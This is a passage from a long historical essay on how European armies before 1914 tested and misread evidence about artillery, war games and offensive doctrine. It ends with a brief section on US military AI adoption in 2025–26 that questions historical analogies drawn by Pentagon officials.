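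Heavy artillery also met resistance in the German army, but its supporters won. They wanted it for two problems, frontier forts and field trenches. After 1871 France built a line of forts along its eastern frontier and Russia fortified its western one, so a German army could not advance far in either direction without siege guns. At Plevna in 1877, Turkish soldiers dug in and beat off repeated Russian attacks, and the Russian field guns could not reach them behind their earthworks. Germans concluded that they might meet such trenches anywhere.

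The guns for attacking forts belonged to the foot artillery, which was a separate branch from the field artillery and had its own inspectorate from 1887. It had hardly any horses, and in the early exercises it hired both teams and drivers. Field gunners looked down on it.

In October 1888 the German artillery fired a 12 cm gun at entrenched infantry targets and found it too weak. Some officers hoped that new high-explosive shells would make light guns powerful enough, but nobody could say when the shells would be ready, so the trials continued with howitzers of 13.5, 15 and 17 cm. Only a 40 kg shell containing 10 to 12 kg of explosive broke through the thicker covered trenches. A 13.5 cm shell carrying that much explosive would have been too long to fly accurately. According to *Development of German Heavy Artillery* by the collector Ralph Lovett, which draws largely on a German technical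 history, the testing commission chose 15 cm on 8 May 1891. Krupp then used nickel steel to make a howitzer light enough for six heavy horses to pull.

Infantry and field artillery commanders still complained that heavy guns would lengthen and slow the marching columns. In a 1900 shooting competition, heavy howitzers did far better than light ones against dug-in batteries. That summer the Kaiser watched the heavy howitzers fire at Munster and told his officers that a commander who failed to use them would be neglecting his duty. By 1904 the General Staff was advising corps commanders to use them at every opportunity, according to *Artillery Doctrine-4*, a web history of the German army. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until the end of 1905, supported them because he planned a quick offensive in the west and the forts were in his way.

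The argument started again after 1906, when the army adopted a light howitzer with a recoil system. Some officers now thought the heavy howitzer unnecessary, and representatives of the General Staff wanted a single 13.5 cm howitzer to replace both. But new German regulations on field fortification had just prescribed stronger shelters, roofed with two layers of rails. The artillery built some of these shelters at its Kummersdorf range and fired at them for several months. The existing 15 cm shell could not penetrate them, and a 13.5 cm shell with enough explosive would again have been too long, so the General Staff had to give up the idea of a single howitzer.

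The inspector of the foot artillery, General von Dulitz, also pointed out that the field gun's shrapnel was useless against batteries with steel shields. In October 1910 the artillery tested the two howitzers against such batteries at Jüterbog, giving each the same weight of ammunition. This was fair to the light howitzer, because weight limits how many shells a supply column can carry. The light howitzer's fire covered about two battery positions and the heavy one's covered three to four. Since the light howitzer had also done well, the army kept both.

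The army still judged some things badly. In 1913 it chose a new 15 cm howitzer by Krupp over one by Rheinmetall that shot better, because Krupp's was 55 kilograms lighter in a gun of more than two tonnes. During the war the weight difference did not matter, and the springs that returned the barrel after each shot broke in very large numbers.

Tests between 1908 and 1910 had shown that a 15 cm shell could not pierce half a metre of concrete, and that a 21 cm shell could pierce about one metre at most. Max Bauer, an officer on the German General Staff, campaigned almost alone for a 42 cm howitzer that could break the strongest forts. By August 1914 the German army had a handful of them. France had modernised its eastern forts and Belgium had done little to its own, which, according to *Fortifications and the European military balance before 1914*, tempted Germany to go round through Belgium.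 The 42 cm howitzers helped destroy the forts at Liège that August.

German gunners were more divided over indirect fire than their success at Le Cateau suggests. Reformers who cited Manchuria wanted covered positions, while traditionalists preferred to gallop up and fire in the open. The 1907 regulations were a compromise. *Artillery Doctrine-4* treats them as the point at which indirect fire became the main method, but a German officer's retrospect in The Field Artillery Journal shows that gunners still expected to fire mostly from exposed positions at the climax of the infantry fight. Headlam did something similar, but the German gunners had trained for both methods, and other officers complained on manoeuvres that they could no longer see the artillery.

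### What separated the three armies

The German army knew what it had to destroy, so its gunners could build copies of covered trenches and concrete roofs and test which shells went through. Krause says that its early purchase of heavy guns was "not a result of great tactical foresight" but a response to the forts. This is mostly right, although the trials of 1888 and 1910 were about trenches and shielded batteries, and an army interested only in forts would not have needed a howitzer that six horses could pull. France expected to fight in the open and planned no sieges, except perhaps of Metz. Krause thinks France began buying modern heavy guns mainly because Germany had them. The British dispute was harder to settle by experiment, because trials on a range can measure how many guns survive behind a hill but not whether infantry hold on longer with guns beside them.

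Lack of money slowed the French and led the Germans to reuse poor barrels. It does not explain the British case, since hiding a battery requires little more than some telephones, wire and practice.

The people in charge probably mattered more. German heavy gunners had their own inspectorate to argue for them, a testing commission whose results could outweigh the General Staff's views, and an emperor who liked their guns. In France the general staff, the technical services, the war minister and parliament could each delay a howitzer, and Joffre had less authority over the technicians than his German counterparts had. In Britain the senior gunners who disliked indirect fire also decided how the artillery would train.

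The British artillery had evidence but did not follow it when making decisions. France misinterpreted the evidence about concealed guns, and it did not equip its army with howitzers even after its generals had accepted the case for them. Germany acted on the evidence about heavy guns at every step, including training, but gave its batteries too few telephones to make full use of the guns.

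## War games, staff rides and manoeuvres before 1914

German gunners could test a 15 cm shell against a covered trench by building the trench and firing at it. A general staff could not test a campaign this way, so officers played it out on maps, rode over the ground where they expected to fight, and held manoeuvres with troops. Before 1914 these exercises produced some accurate warnings but also much false reassurance, mostly because of choices the organisers had made beforehand.

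### How a war game ran

Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian lieutenant, published his rules for a war game in 1824. He replaced his father's model landscape with a map at 1:8,000. According to Vego's *German War Gaming* (2012), the umpire began by giving both sides an outline of the war, and the commanders wrote their orders. The umpire then moved the troops on the map and told each side only what it could have seen or heard. When troops met, a second umpire worked out the losses from tables that allowed for firepower and terrain. The commanders learned only as much of the result as they would have known in the field, and then wrote new orders.

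Reisswitz's game became official training in the Prussian army, but many officers found the tables tedious. In 1876 Colonel Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the written rules and letting an experienced umpire decide the results. Klemens Meckel, who later taught the Japanese army, also wanted fewer rules but would have kept those for the effects of fire. Verdy's "free" game was quicker and more popular. Its weakness was that the umpire's opinion decided the questions on which officers disagreed, such as whether good infantry could cross open ground under rifle fire.

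On a staff ride, officers travelled to the real ground without troops and worked through an imaginary campaign there. Schlieffen, as chief of the German General Staff, usually held two a year. Each lasted ten to fourteen days and set two teams of 25 to 35 staff officers against each other. The officers learned about roads and hills, but not how long tired troops take to get moving in the morning. Manoeuvres could teach them that because they used real troops, but the troops fired blanks, so umpires still had to guess the effect of live fire.

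### One attack, four results

The umpire's figures could decide a game. Suppose 1,000 men attack 300 defenders across 600 metres of open ground, and the rules give the attackers the position if at least 500 of them reach it. With the magazine rifle from the earlier calculation, each defender fires 72 rounds while the attackers walk across, for a total of 21,600 rounds.

The umpire needs to know how many of those rounds hit. The Italian soldiers who fired at a plate hit it with 11 per cent of their shots. Frightened men shoot worse, but nobody before 1914 knew how much worse, so one umpire might divide the Italian figure by five and another by four.

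| Umpire's assumption | Rounds fired | Share that hit | Attackers hit | Attackers who arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian figure divided by five | 21,600 | 2.2% | 475 | 525 | Succeeds |
| Italian figure divided by four | 21,600 | 2.75% | 594 | 406 | Fails |
| Divided by five, plus one machine gun | 23,100 | 2.2% | 508 | 492 | Fails |
| Divided by four, but with the needle gun of 1870 | 4,500 | 2.75% | 124 | 876 | Succeeds |

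Both umpires could defend their figure, and the attackers' plan is the same in every row. After the game, officers would probably discuss the plan. The last row is more worrying, because an army still using its 1870 tables would have kept teaching its officers that this attack works easily.

The German staff left machine guns out of its war games because it had no reliable figures for the losses they caused, according to Caffrey's *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*. Leaving out a weapon for lack of data amounts to assuming that it kills nobody. Helmuth von Moltke the younger, Schlieffen's successor, corrected the omission by using data from the Russo-Japanese War, according to a passage from Caffrey's article quoted in Isegoria's *Wargaming the Schlieffen Plan* (2007).

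### Schlieffen's games and Moltke's corrections

In his war games, Schlieffen offered no official solutions, made his officers defend their decisions, and often gave the German side extra difficulties. Yet the invasions of France through Belgium that he played from 1897 regularly ended with the French army encircled.

In 1905 Schlieffen played a war game against his best staff officers, commanding a German force that wheeled through Belgium and crossed the Seine west of Paris. Halstead describes the game in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, using notes that survived by chance in the players' private papers. Schlieffen's opponents prepared four French counterattacks and played three of them, then changed the French plans and played again. This was a serious test, although the historian Gerhard Gross argues that Schlieffen deliberately left out the French reply he considered most dangerous.

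The game also assumed that Germany would fight only France, since Russia had not recovered from Manchuria. In 1914 Moltke sent the army through Belgium while Germany was also at war with Russia. Halstead thinks Moltke did not know about this assumption, but that is hard to believe because Schlieffen's memorandum on the plan states it.

German war games are an unreliable guide to German war plans. Terence Zuber used the staff rides of 1906 and 1908, which centred on counterattacks against a French invasion, to argue that Schlieffen never intended the great march into France. Gross and Robert Foley reply that the rides were for training, and they have the better case. In one exercise in late 1905, the Germans put seven-eighths of their army in the east, which matched none of the real deployment plans. The staff also circulated its game records fairly widely but burned most or all copies of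 old deployment plans.

Wilhelm II liked to take command at manoeuvres, and most historians say Schlieffen let him win. Caffrey writes that the Kaiser agreed to stop strategising on staff rides after Moltke told him privately that it was shutting down debate. Moltke's widow gave a similar account in her foreword to his collected papers, *Erinnerungen* (1922). She wrote that when the two men discussed Moltke succeeding Schlieffen in January 1905, a year before he took over, Moltke said he would accept only if the Kaiser did not interfere in military command, and that the Kaiser kept to this until August 1914. She was defending her husband against the charge that he had lost the war, but Caffrey's account makes hers more believable.

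Moltke's best-known discovery came when he gamed the march through Belgium and the two armies on the outer right wing ran out of ammunition two days before the end of the campaign. In response, he formed two motorised ammunition battalions, the first in any army, but the German heavy guns still outran their supplies at the Marne.

Vego criticises the staff for never playing out the political results of invading Belgium, and says that British entry into the war took the Germans by surprise. The claim of surprise is probably too strong for the army, since in another of Schlieffen's 1905 games six British divisions fought beside the French in Flanders.

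### Grierson's game of 1905

In the spring of 1905 Major General James Grierson, the director of military operations, held a war game on sending a British expeditionary force to Belgium. The British General Staff was new, and British officers had little experience of using games for planning. Loreto, in *The Simla War Game of 1903*, writes that the game Lord Kitchener ordered in India in 1903 was almost certainly the first that British forces used for planning above the tactical level.

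In Grierson's scenario, a German invasion of France had stalled at the French frontier forts, and some months into the war the Germans attacked through Belgium with about seven corps. The British, as then organised, needed at least three weeks to reach Belgium. Colonel William Robertson commanded the Germans, and the other teams played the British and Belgian armies. In each of nine turns, the players read an intelligence report and wrote orders, and the umpires decided what happened.

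Robertson marched south of the river Meuse, pushing the Belgians north. As he reached the French frontier, British and Belgian troops attacked his right flank and took the town of Ciney. The director ruled that they could not have held the town, but that the attack would have thrown the strained German supply system into chaos. Robertson concluded that the Germans would be very hard to stop unless the British came quickly and in strength.

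He was right, but other readers apparently drew a different lesson. The historian John Gooch, whom Halstead quotes, found that the game left the army believing that Britain would have time and space, because the Germans would enter Belgium only after months of war and would stay mostly south of the Meuse. The army took some years to abandon this idea, which was an assumption Grierson had written into the scenario, not a result of playing the game. In August 1914 the Germans entered Belgium at once, sent their strongest forces north of the Meuse, and met the British at Mons within three weeks.

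Modern writers have made the opposite mistake of giving a game too much credit. The British defence ministry's handbook on war gaming credits the 1905 game with foreseeing the Schlieffen plan. Grierson correctly guessed that the Germans would come through Belgium, but he guessed it before the game started. Halstead also finds no direct link between the game and the revision of Britain's mobilisation plans about five years later.

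### What Kuropatkin saw on manoeuvres

Kuropatkin, Russia's war minister before he went to Manchuria, led one side in the grand manoeuvres at Kursk in 1902. In October 1903, four months before the war with Japan began, he sent the Tsar a frank report on what he had seen there and at other exercises.

Staff officers wrote orders all night and had them printed, and the orders arrived late. In 1899 Kuropatkin found divisional commanders who had received the order to march two hours after they should have left. Infantry advanced to within 800 paces of the enemy almost without firing, then attacked in dense columns. Batteries used up their shells on unimportant targets and had none left for the assault. Soldiers rarely practised digging, partly because they had to fill in every trench afterwards.

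He also described how the exercises perpetuated these faults. Commanders were giving up the habit of discussing mistakes on the spot. When they did criticise, they often condemned an officer only for not doing what they would have done. Junior commanders learned to find out what their senior liked and to "play up" to it.

Kuropatkin published the report after his defeat, when he had a strong motive to show that he had foreseen the trouble. But it is dated before the war, and parts of it reflect badly on him, such as his admission that headquarters had been slow to issue new manuals. Four months was too short to retrain an army. General Dragomirov and the other district commanders had in any case been free to train their troops according to their own theories.

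Brist describes both the assault and the counter-assault in the 1906 manoeuvres at Krasnoe Selo as disasters. Over the next few years British and American observers saw the infantry improve, but they thought the gunners still had trouble placing and using their guns.

### The game at Kiev

Russia's generals were less willing to be tested. Aleksei Polivanov, a former deputy war minister, described the problem in 1920 in *К истории Великой войны* ("Towards a History of the Great War"). In Vienna in 1910 he heard about long war games for all the officers Austria meant to give high commands in a war with Russia. The Austrians planned to check some of the games' conclusions through manoeuvres, technical trials and reconnaissance. Polivanov persuaded the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, to try a large game, and in December the staff laid out its maps in the Winter Palace. The Tsar's court cancelled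 the game on the day it was due to begin.

Halstead, who dates the episode to 1911, blames the Tsar's cousin, Grand Duke Nicholas, who did not want generals to sit "examinations". Polivanov thought it more likely that several district commanders had complained. Some of them later told him that there was no point in putting commanders in separate rooms when they could sit together and talk.

Sukhomlinov's war game finally took place at Kiev in April 1914. Halstead shows that the general staff held it mainly to win over senior officers who disliked its war plan. One of these critics, General Nikolai Klyuev, had wanted more troops against Austria and no attack on East Prussia, and the staff had already moved him from Warsaw to the Caucasus. Writers on war gaming often wrongly describe the game as a rehearsal of the invasion of East Prussia, in which the Russians learned that the Masurian Lakes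 would separate their two armies and ignored the lesson.

In the game the Germans attacked first and pushed the Russian First Army close to defeat, with the Second Army too far away to help. Then the British landed in France, three German corps left East Prussia to meet them, and the Russians recovered and began to invade. The campaign against Austria went roughly to plan. The organisers concluded that their plan was sound, but if the three German corps had stayed, they would have had to explain a near disaster. When war came in August, Moltke did the opposite and moved two corps from France to the east because the Russian advance alarmed him.

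The organisers also paid little attention to supply. According to Polivanov, participants pointed out that the army was short of shells and medical equipment, but nobody acted on it. On 25 August 1914, after eight days of continuous marching, the chief of staff of the Second Army reported that bakeries had arrived late, that supply columns were 40 per cent short of wagons, and that some units had eaten two-thirds of their biscuit. 1914-1918-online's *Warfare 1914-1918 (Russian Empire)* (2015) explains that the First Army halted because it had outrun its supplies, which left the Germans free to turn on the Second.

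### The German report in Russian hands

The 1905 German war game with the six British divisions gave a much better forecast of Russia's 1914 invasion of East Prussia. Schlieffen let his enemies attack first, and two Russian armies invaded, one from the river Niemen and one from the Narew. They made mistakes much like those the Russians made in 1914, and the Germans beat them so badly that by the fortieth day of mobilisation most of the German troops in the east were free to go west.

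Russia had a report of a 1905 German war game, and Polivanov quotes its conclusion. According to the report, almost every German officer who played the Russian side sent one army north of the Masurian Lakes and the other round the south, confident that he would crush the German side between them. Each time, the German side slipped away and struck the left flank of the southern army.

In August 1914 General Yakov Zhilinsky, who had commanded the same front in the Kiev war game, ordered this advance. The Germans moved most of their troops by rail against the southern army under General Aleksandr Samsonov and destroyed it. Polivanov gives its losses as 40,000 killed and 125,000 captured, including 30,000 wounded. On 27 August Klyuev, who had just taken over one of Samsonov's corps, telegraphed that the Germans were carrying out their war games and that he would bear this in mind the next day.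 Polivanov did not know whether Samsonov saw the message. Samsonov did not order a retreat that day, when it might still have saved most of his army.

Whatever Russian planners thought of the report, they knew that three railway lines could carry German troops to the Russian left. They could have discounted the report because it described German victories in a German game, judged by German umpires. Polivanov, who replaced Sukhomlinov as war minister in 1915, was not a neutral witness either. Russia had promised France an early attack, which made an invasion of East Prussia hard to avoid. The warning would still have been useful to Samsonov, the commander in the field, but he had been governing Turkestan since 1909 and had not taken part in the Kiev war game.

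Russia saw and reported the German evidence but did not act on it when making decisions, and most of Kuropatkin's criticisms did not change how it trained its troops. Readers of Grierson's game misinterpreted it by taking his assumptions for results. Moltke's finding about ammunition did change how his army was equipped, though on a small scale.

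## Why the evidence was misread: the historians' explanations

Joseph Joffre, who led the French army into the war, wrote in his memoirs of a "cult of the offensive" among its officers and admitted there was something unreasoned about it. In 1984 the American journal *International Security* published an issue on 1914 and the nuclear age, and Joffre's phrase became the name of the thesis that armies before 1914 overrated attack for reasons other than the evidence. Some historians answer that officers read the evidence sensibly, and others that the worst losses of 1914 had causes other than this faith in attack.

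### Why an army might prefer to attack

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argued that every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913, while rifles, barbed wire and railways were giving defenders a growing advantage. He found faith in the offensive well outside the armies too. President Fallières thought only the offensive suited the temperament of French soldiers. Some Belgian officers wanted their small army to attack so that nobody would ignore it. Many Germans expected neutral states to side with whoever looked strongest, which would make conquest easier as it went on. Van Evera thought these beliefs helped to cause the war, because a government that thinks attack is easy sees more to gain by moving first and more to fear from a neighbour who does.

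Jack Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive*, explained why soldiers in particular favour the offensive. An attacker can follow his own plan, while a defender has to improvise. A war plan that depends on an early attack leaves diplomats little to do. An army that promises a quick, easy victory wins public support and money. Snyder thought these preferences did most damage where civilians had lost control of the army or lost its trust. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, he argued that an army's organisational needs may shape its doctrine more than its weapons do.

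France is his best case. French republicans wanted shorter military service, and soldiers and politicians agreed that short-service conscripts could only defend, so officers who wanted longer service had a motive to say that France must attack. In the Dreyfus affair, the army convicted an innocent Jewish officer of treason and fought for years against admitting it. A new government then chose commanders for their politics and cut service to two years. Younger officers around Colonel Louis de Grandmaison responded with a doctrine of unrelenting attack. In 1911 General Victor Michel, who would have commanded the army in a war, proposed a defensive line along the Belgian border, using reservists. Joffre and other generals used Grandmaison's ideas to discredit the plan, and the government dismissed Michel and gave Joffre his job. Three-year service returned in 1913. In 1914 the Germans came through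 Belgium, with reservists in their front line.

Snyder's strongest argument is that new evidence cannot explain why France and Russia switched to more offensive plans. France had planned a moderate counter-offensive until 1911, and Russia planned to stand on the defensive until about 1912. Their weapons hardly changed in those years, and both had known about the fighting in Manchuria since 1905. In Russia, Yuri Danilov of the general staff wanted to attack Germany, while Mikhail Alekseev and the regional commanders preferred to attack Austria-Hungary. Nobody had the authority to choose between them, so the army prepared both attacks and made neither strong enough.

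Alliances are another possible reason for the switch. In 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025), David Morgan-Owen argues that Joffre attacked in August 1914 mainly to hold German troops in the west while Russia invaded East Prussia, and that he did not expect to win the war in one battle. Danilov feared that France would collapse if Russia waited. This seems right, and it considerably weakens the idea of a cult. But a promise to attack does not explain why an army would do so with hardly any heavy howitzers.

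Morgan-Owen also doubts that generals expected a short war. The German staff feared a long war, which it thought quite possible, and so planned a quick campaign. Van Evera concedes in a note that some officers understood the new power of the defence. The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi, for instance, wrote that defence was the stronger form of fighting but that attack was far better for conducting a war as a whole. That view is defensible for a country with enemies on two sides, which could hold every trench and still lose through exhaustion.

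Snyder also accused the German staff of rigging its war games. In its games around 1900, a small German force could stop a French attack. In 1912, when Austria-Hungary wanted more help against Russia, the staff played a game in which the main German army went east and the French overran Alsace-Lorraine. The organisers had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the attackers and cut the defenders to an unrealistic number. The French army had become more aggressive by 1912, so a worse result was reasonable, but it is harder to find an honest reason for adding the Dutch troops.

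The thesis does not fit every case. European staffs disregarded the evidence from the trenches of Petersburg in the 1860s, a generation before the cult of the offensive that Van Evera describes. And the German army, which Snyder considers thoroughly committed to attack, learned more than any other from trials of heavy howitzers, because it needed the guns to attack forts. Officers who want to attack will study whatever helps them do it, but they are more likely to overlook evidence that the attack itself will fail.

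### Morale as an answer to firepower

Antulio Echevarria, a historian and former US Army officer, rejects the view that generals did not understand modern weapons. *Tomorrow's Army* (Echevarria, 1998) shows that military writers before 1914 knew rifles and artillery had made a zone of a thousand metres or more deadly to cross. Many expected battles to resemble sieges. They also knew that war would become a contest of attrition if nobody could cross this zone, and they badly wanted to avoid that.

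Echevarria finds three assumptions in their work: the zone had grown deadlier, enough well-aimed fire might still let infantry cross it, and an army had to cross it to win. The regulations of Britain, France, Germany and the United States told infantry to advance in small, loose groups and short rushes. All available guns and rifles would then fire on the decisive point before the final assault. Men spread out like this are harder for officers to control, and many will lie down and stay there, so the armies tried to strengthen their men's will to go on. Echevarria's later paper, *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002), describes the aim as making "man worthy of machine".

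On this account, the theorists' mistake was their assumption about fire. Superior fire could get infantry into a trench, but the theorists had not worked out how to deal with several lines of trenches or how to exploit a gap. They could not find out in peacetime, because nobody could hold large manoeuvres with live ammunition.

The armies they were writing for made the problem harder. Older military theory held that only long-service professionals could deliver an attack and that conscripts were fit only to defend. After 1870 the continental powers replaced their professionals with short-service conscripts and roughly doubled their standing armies. By 1914 France and Germany each had more than 800,000 men under arms in peacetime. Under the old theory these armies were fit only to defend, yet their generals meant to attack with them. One reason was that a country could not keep so many men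 away from work for long, so it wanted a quick victory.

Some officers also thought their societies had grown too soft for modern war. The German writer Wilhelm Balck blamed city life, and General de Négrier complained that French upbringing produced cowards.

Whether officers wanted morale to accompany firepower or replace it matters a great deal. Charles Ardant du Picq, a French colonel who died in the war of 1870, recognised that battle was becoming deadlier and argued that soldiers would need both morale and training to endure it. Foch admired him, and in a letter printed at the front of the American edition of Ardant du Picq's *Battle Studies* (1921), he called moral force "the most powerful element in the strength of armies". Kuehn (2014), in *The Great War*, thinks Foch and his followers adopted Ardant du Picq's point about morale but did much less about training, which is slow and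 expensive in a large conscript army. Jouko, in the Finnish article *Tulta päin!*, goes further and describes a French doctrine in which superior morale was meant to make up for poor equipment.

Echevarria's argument therefore fits the German infantry regulations of 1906 and the French ones of 1904 well. It fits the French army of 1914 less well, because the French parliament had cancelled a light howitzer and the generals expected to attack without one. Some French officers were relying on soldiers to make up for the missing machines.

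### The attacker had won

Writing for HistoryNet, Robert Citino imagines a European staff officer in 1910 who expects a general war soon and is studying the Russo-Japanese War. The officer reads that the Japanese charged nine times at Nanshan and held the hill by evening, and that they failed repeatedly at Port Arthur until they took 203 Metre Hill. Citino thinks the officer would probably decide that the winners had kept attacking and accepted the losses, and vow to be as determined himself. He doubts the officer would conclude that machine guns had made attacks impossible. On this view, the armies of 1914 were applying a lesson from Manchuria. Kuehn agrees that the lesson was misleading but not unreasonable, especially since the Japanese played down how close they had come to a stalemate.

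Wenger takes the opposite view in *Lessons Not Learned*, an article in the Austrian army's journal. He thinks the war, above all at Port Arthur, had already shown the main features of the First World War, and that its many observers failed to draw the necessary conclusions.

Wenger looks at how the fighting went and Citino at who won. A staff officer in 1910 had information about both. Jonathan Bailey, whose work the Modern War Institute essay reconsiders, points out that Japanese attacks succeeded only where the Russians' morale gave way. He also thinks the Japanese learned from their losses, and by the end were attacking more like the German stormtroops of 1917 than the infantry of 1914. So Citino's officer could have decided that attacks win wars but should not be made the way the Japanese made them at Nanshan. Négrier reached roughly this conclusion in 1906.

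None of the large armies chose defence, though at least one should have if the evidence had simply been balanced. Part of the reason is that Russia had fought defensively against Japan and lost. But ambiguous evidence also left officers free to choose what they already wanted, which Snyder's argument helps explain. Some of the evidence was clear, such as the report recommending that the French army stop wearing bright colours.

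### Rank, social attitudes and wishful thinking

In *Military History and the Pathology of Lessons Learned* (2006), Bailey argued that armies saw the lessons of Manchuria through "distorting lenses of political intrigue, social attitude, military orthodoxy, and wishful thinking". His account assumes that the reports from the war were good. One French study concluded that it was almost impossible to break a front protected by powerful weapons and field defences, however brave the attackers were and however many of them their commanders sacrificed. The French army kept believing in a decisive offensive. In Britain, Douglas Haig, who later commanded the British armies in France, thought that dismounting to shoot would harm the cavalry's morale.

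Tim Travers made a similar case about British officers in a 1979 article, which Van Evera uses, on their response to Bloch and the Boer War. Both the 1909 regulations and Launcelot Kiggell, then a colonel, treated moral qualities as the main cause of success in battle. General R. C. B. Haking wrote that the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". These are statements of faith, and a firing trial probably would not have changed Haking's mind.

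Cavalry may be a poor example of social attitudes leading armies to misread evidence, though it is the usual one. Badsey (2007) argues that the picture of reactionary cavalry officers comes from a partisan reading of the Boer War, which the cavalry's critics inside the army encouraged. According to Badsey, reformers were already introducing dismounted tactics before that war, and the cavalry's troubles in South Africa were largely failures of supply. Historians who blame snobbery may therefore be repeating the critics' side of that dispute. Nor can the attitudes of British gentlemen be the chief reason Britain had so few machine guns in 1914, because the main armies all had about two per battalion.

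Bailey's explanation is much more convincing for the senior British gunners, who had the rank to block indirect fire without having to win an argument about shells. It also fits Russia, where junior commanders flattered their seniors and the court cancelled a war game.

### Inexperience

Michael Howard attributed the worst losses of 1914 less to doctrine than to inexperience and scale. Attacking by short rushes is difficult even for regular soldiers, because one group must fire while another runs, and the artillery must stop shelling a trench just before the infantry reaches it. In August 1914 many of the attackers were reservists who had left civilian jobs a few weeks earlier, and their officers had never commanded so many men. An army could therefore have read all its evidence correctly and still have suffered terrible losses.

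If Howard was right, losses should have fallen as the troops gained experience. French deaths per month did fall. About 300,000 French soldiers died in the last five months of 1914 (60,000 a month), about 350,000 in 1915 (29,000 a month), and about 250,000 in 1916 (21,000 a month), even though 1916 included Verdun and the Somme. But after the autumn of 1914 the armies spent most of their time in trenches, which protect inexperienced men too, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall came from experience.

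The first day of the Somme, 1 July 1916, is a better comparison because two armies attacked side by side. The British lost about 57,000 men, most of them for little or no ground. The French, to their south, succeeded overwhelmingly, according to Philpott and Boff's *Introduction* (2019), and the British corps next to them also did well. The historian Elizabeth Greenhalgh, whom the Modern War Institute essay cites against Howard, notes that British soldiers still attacked in close ranks while the French had moved on to better tactics. She is right about the tactics, but this does not really count against Howard. The French had two years' experience of mass fighting, while many British divisions were new, and commanders tend to keep raw troops in simple formations because they do not trust them with harder ones. The French also had more heavy guns per mile of front.

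1914-1918-online's *On the Road to Modern War* (2014) describes how gunners obsessed with horses in 1914 had become scientists and mathematicians by 1918. Over the same years the basic infantry unit shrank to about a dozen men with their own light machine gun. Spencer Jones (2021), in *Boer War to World War Tactics and Training in the British Army*, thinks that the lessons of the Boer War gave British regulars skills that proved valuable in 1914. The regulars still suffered very heavy losses.

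Philpott and Boff agree that the armies adapted fast, and add that the armies were still debating doctrine when the war began. They also quote the French general Charles Mangin, who said "whatever you do, you lose a lot of men". Experience made attacks more successful, but casualties stayed high. Some of the losses that people blame on doctrine in 1914 were therefore due to the size of the armies and the power of their weapons, and a better reading of the evidence would not have prevented them.

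### Telling the explanations apart

How dissenters lost helps show whether the evidence was unclear, in which case we would expect them to have lost an argument, or whether rank or institutional interest decided the matter. The only answer to McMahon's case for more machine guns was a general faith in the bayonet. Michel lost his post, and the two battery commanders at Le Cateau received an order. The American Civil War looks different because there was hardly anyone to overrule. Even Scheibert, who described the trenches so well, did not tell Berlin to prepare for them. This supports Dubrulle's side of the argument with Luvaas, since the staffs had other needs at the time.

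France and Germany could both read about the howitzers at Port Arthur, but only Germany bought such howitzers in large numbers. The difference came from Germany's plans to attack French forts and from the ability of its heavy gunners to get attention for their trials. The quality of the evidence and the love of attack cannot explain it, because both armies had them in common.

| Case | Explanation that fits best | Explanation that fits badly |
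|---|---|---|
| European neglect of the American Civil War | Evidence open to several readings | Cult of the offensive, which came later |
| French conclusions from Manchuria | Institutional preference for attack, helped by ambiguous evidence | Ignorance of firepower |
| French lack of howitzers | Wishful thinking about the 75 mm gun | Inexperience |
| British refusal of more machine guns | Faith in morale over firepower | Attitudes peculiar to British officers |
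| British resistance to indirect fire | Rank and social attitudes | Institutional preference for attack |
| Russia's cancelled and flawed war games | Rank, and no authority able to settle disputes | Lack of evidence |
| Infantry losses of August 1914 | Inexperience and scale, made worse by doctrine | Any explanation on its own |

The judgement on French howitzers is the least secure, because money, politics and a sincere belief in mobile war all played a part.

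### Bloch and the danger of hindsight

Later writers praise the Warsaw banker Jan Bloch more than any other dissenter. His forecast of entrenched armies and stalemate describes the Western Front in 1915 very well, but Echevarria points out that it differed little from what many professional soldiers expected. Bloch disagreed with them by concluding that war would cease because governments could no longer use it for any rational purpose. Officers replied, correctly, that hatred, nationalism and religion would go on causing wars however ruinous those wars became.

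His other forecasts were mixed. He expected a great war to destroy all existing political organisations. The First World War brought down the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires, but Britain and France kept their political systems and won. He did not foresee that armies would learn to break trench lines, as they had by 1918. The war in the east, where the front was far longer, never settled into the stalemate he described.

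A general staff in 1900 could not know which of its critics would prove right. The novelist H. G. Wells predicted in 1902 that submarines would do little except suffocate their crews, and that aeroplanes would not fly until about 1950. Richard Gatling advertised his early machine gun as a way for the US Army to save men and money, claiming that two could replace a regiment. Applin was right about indirect machine-gun fire but wrong to think the gun belonged mainly with the cavalry. Historians seldom write about officers who demanded radical change and were mistaken, so dissenters seem to have been right more often than they were.

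Nordlund warns that historians who study Manchuria for the lessons that Europeans failed to learn risk treating it as a rehearsal for 1914, though nobody who watched it knew that 1914 was coming. In Echevarria's view, the prewar assumptions about crossing the deadly zone still seemed valid for most of the first eight weeks on the Western Front, and for longer in the east. Because Bloch thought a great war would be senseless, he had little advice for a general who had promised an ally that he would attack within a fortnight.

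## Fielding and testing AI in the US military, 2025–26

In 2020 Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told an online audience that he traced his worries to 1914. According to Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks*, he described great powers that went to war after decades of relative peace, with technology they did not really understand, and sent lancers against machine guns. He thought an army that planned in the old way against an enemy using AI would be making the same mistake. As a Marine intelligence officer, he had briefed commanders from day-old charts while small units went into danger without current information.

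Groen's historical comparison is loose. British cavalry fought very well on foot in 1914, and machine guns were scarce. Groen was talking about slow staff work, and Kuropatkin's manoeuvres, where orders arrived late, are a closer parallel. The only lesson Groen drew from 1914 was to adopt new technology sooner. But the French army adopted its 75 mm gun before anyone else had one like it, and trusted it so much that it went to war without a light howitzer.

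In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, proposed a new command for drones and robots. He named the team building it after the Battle of Agincourt, the English victory of 1415, which he credited to "a new technology — the longbow". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) points out that France eventually won the war. The longbow was also not new in 1415. English archers had used it against the French at Crécy in 1346, and many had practised with it since boyhood. Agincourt is therefore a better example of an army's mastery of a weapon than of its adoption of a new one.

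### Orders for speed

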